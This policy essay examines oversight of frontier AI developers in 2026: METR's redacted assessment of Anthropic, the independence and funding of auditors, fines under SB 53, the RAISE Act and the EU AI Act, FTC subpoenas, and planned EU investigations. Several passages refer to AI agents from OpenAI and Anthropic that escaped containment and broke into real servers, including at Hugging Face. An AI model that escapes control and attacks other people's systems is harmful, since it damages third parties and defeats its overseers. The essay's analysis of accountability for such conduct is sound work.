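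Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to the report. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

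Parliament could not see the redacted evidence either. The chair of the Commons committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November, and a week later White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company.

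Anthropic has a serious reason not to publish the evidence, because a recipe for faster AI research could make the race between developers more dangerous. That reason is much weaker for withholding it from a regulator bound to secrecy. A government that wants to rely on an audit should settle beforehand which officials will see the unredacted version.

### The auditor's independence, access and pay

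Anthropic changed its terms for outside reviewers several times in 2026. The most restrictive terms applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered another part of the August report.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review published on 20 October | The internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part, but made no redactions |
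| Review and assessment published on 5 November | The private risk report, internal data and staff | Could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Arrangement announced on 15 October | Access much like that of the company's own risk staff | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories set in advance |

The newest terms for independent evaluators are the best. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access" and publish its results. METR may also say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given the six evaluators equipment and office space. It also quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as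 access.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot remove its examiners, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR itself discloses connections that might require an accountant to step aside: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

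METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in both May and November, which answers some of this criticism. METR's closeness to the industry probably also helps it recruit the few people who understand the models. But the company can still withdraw METR's access, and only a law or a binding contract would prevent that.

Evaluators can also have financial conflicts of interest. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, and METR took no payment for its November work, although it used free tokens (credit for running Anthropic's models). But nonprofits working unpaid won't be able to audit every large developer regularly. Commercial firms have the staff, but they often have other business with the companies they check. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic is also using as an evaluator, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025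 to help its clients adopt Claude.

Accounting has long had this problem. In 2000 the audit firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit.

Changing who picks and pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. The researchers randomly selected some factories, assigned them auditors at random, paid those auditors from a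 central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported far fewer dirty factories as clean, and the factories then cut their pollution.

A government could collect a fee from each large AI developer and assign auditors itself, so that auditors would not fear losing a client. Rechecking the auditors' work would be less effective for AI than for pollution, because judging whether a model is safe is harder than measuring smoke. There are also few qualified auditors to choose from.

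### What a breach can cost

A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can ask a court to fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and not following its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

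The EU's maximum depends on the company's size. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for breaching its duties under the AI Act, giving wrong information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. The ceiling is:

**maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover**

For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the ceiling is the higher limit of €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the ceiling is 3%, or €900 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies, so it matters that the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

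California's penalty is far smaller by comparison. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes, so a single fine would have little effect on it, though fines could add up if a court counted many separate violations.

A fine deters a purely profit-driven company if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from the breach. Suppose a developer would gain 50 million dollars or euros by skipping a promised test. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain, but a €900 million fine would if the chance of paying it were above about 5.6%. Officials can therefore deter more breaches by improving their checks as well as by raising fines.

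Companies also care about their reputation, their staff and their investors. A company that sells shares to the public can be sued for false or misleading statements in its filings, which may be part of why Anthropic made its plainest statement about its threshold in such a filing.

### The FTC's demands

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection investigation that began that summer. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

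Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to its model design.

These demands could give a voluntary promise some legal force. If a company falsely tells customers that independent auditors check its models, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The agency would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. That would be easier to show for a promise on a product page than for a line in the accord that few customers have read.

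A break-in by an escaped agent is harder to fit into consumer law. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid, and that its benefits do not outweigh the injury. Theft of personal data might qualify, but a near miss inside a laboratory probably would not.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It can obtain an order requiring the company to make specific changes, then seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated an earlier privacy order. An order against an AI developer could require regular outside audits for many years, which would give those audits a firmer basis than the accord does.

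### The Commission's planned investigations

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after the break-ins by their agents. Reuters also covered the story.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these events, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). They point to its exemption for research. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market, as well as models developed and used solely for scientific research. OpenAI could invoke these provisions for the research prototype behind most of the damage at Hugging Face.

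The Commission could reply that the exemption for work before release does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and that the agents attacked real servers. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had tried to contain its agents. The Commission would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release the day before the break-in began, although OpenAI might argue that it was testing a different version.

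The Commission can also rely on the duty to manage systemic risk, which applies from the main training run onward, but only to models that a company intends to sell in the EU. Anthropic's cases need the same analysis for each model.

If the courts read the exemption broadly, developers could avoid the Act's duties during the stage when these break-ins happened. A very narrow reading would burden university researchers who never sell anything. EU legislators could prevent both by keeping the exemption for ordinary research but requiring any developer to cooperate with an investigation if its model breaks into someone else's system.
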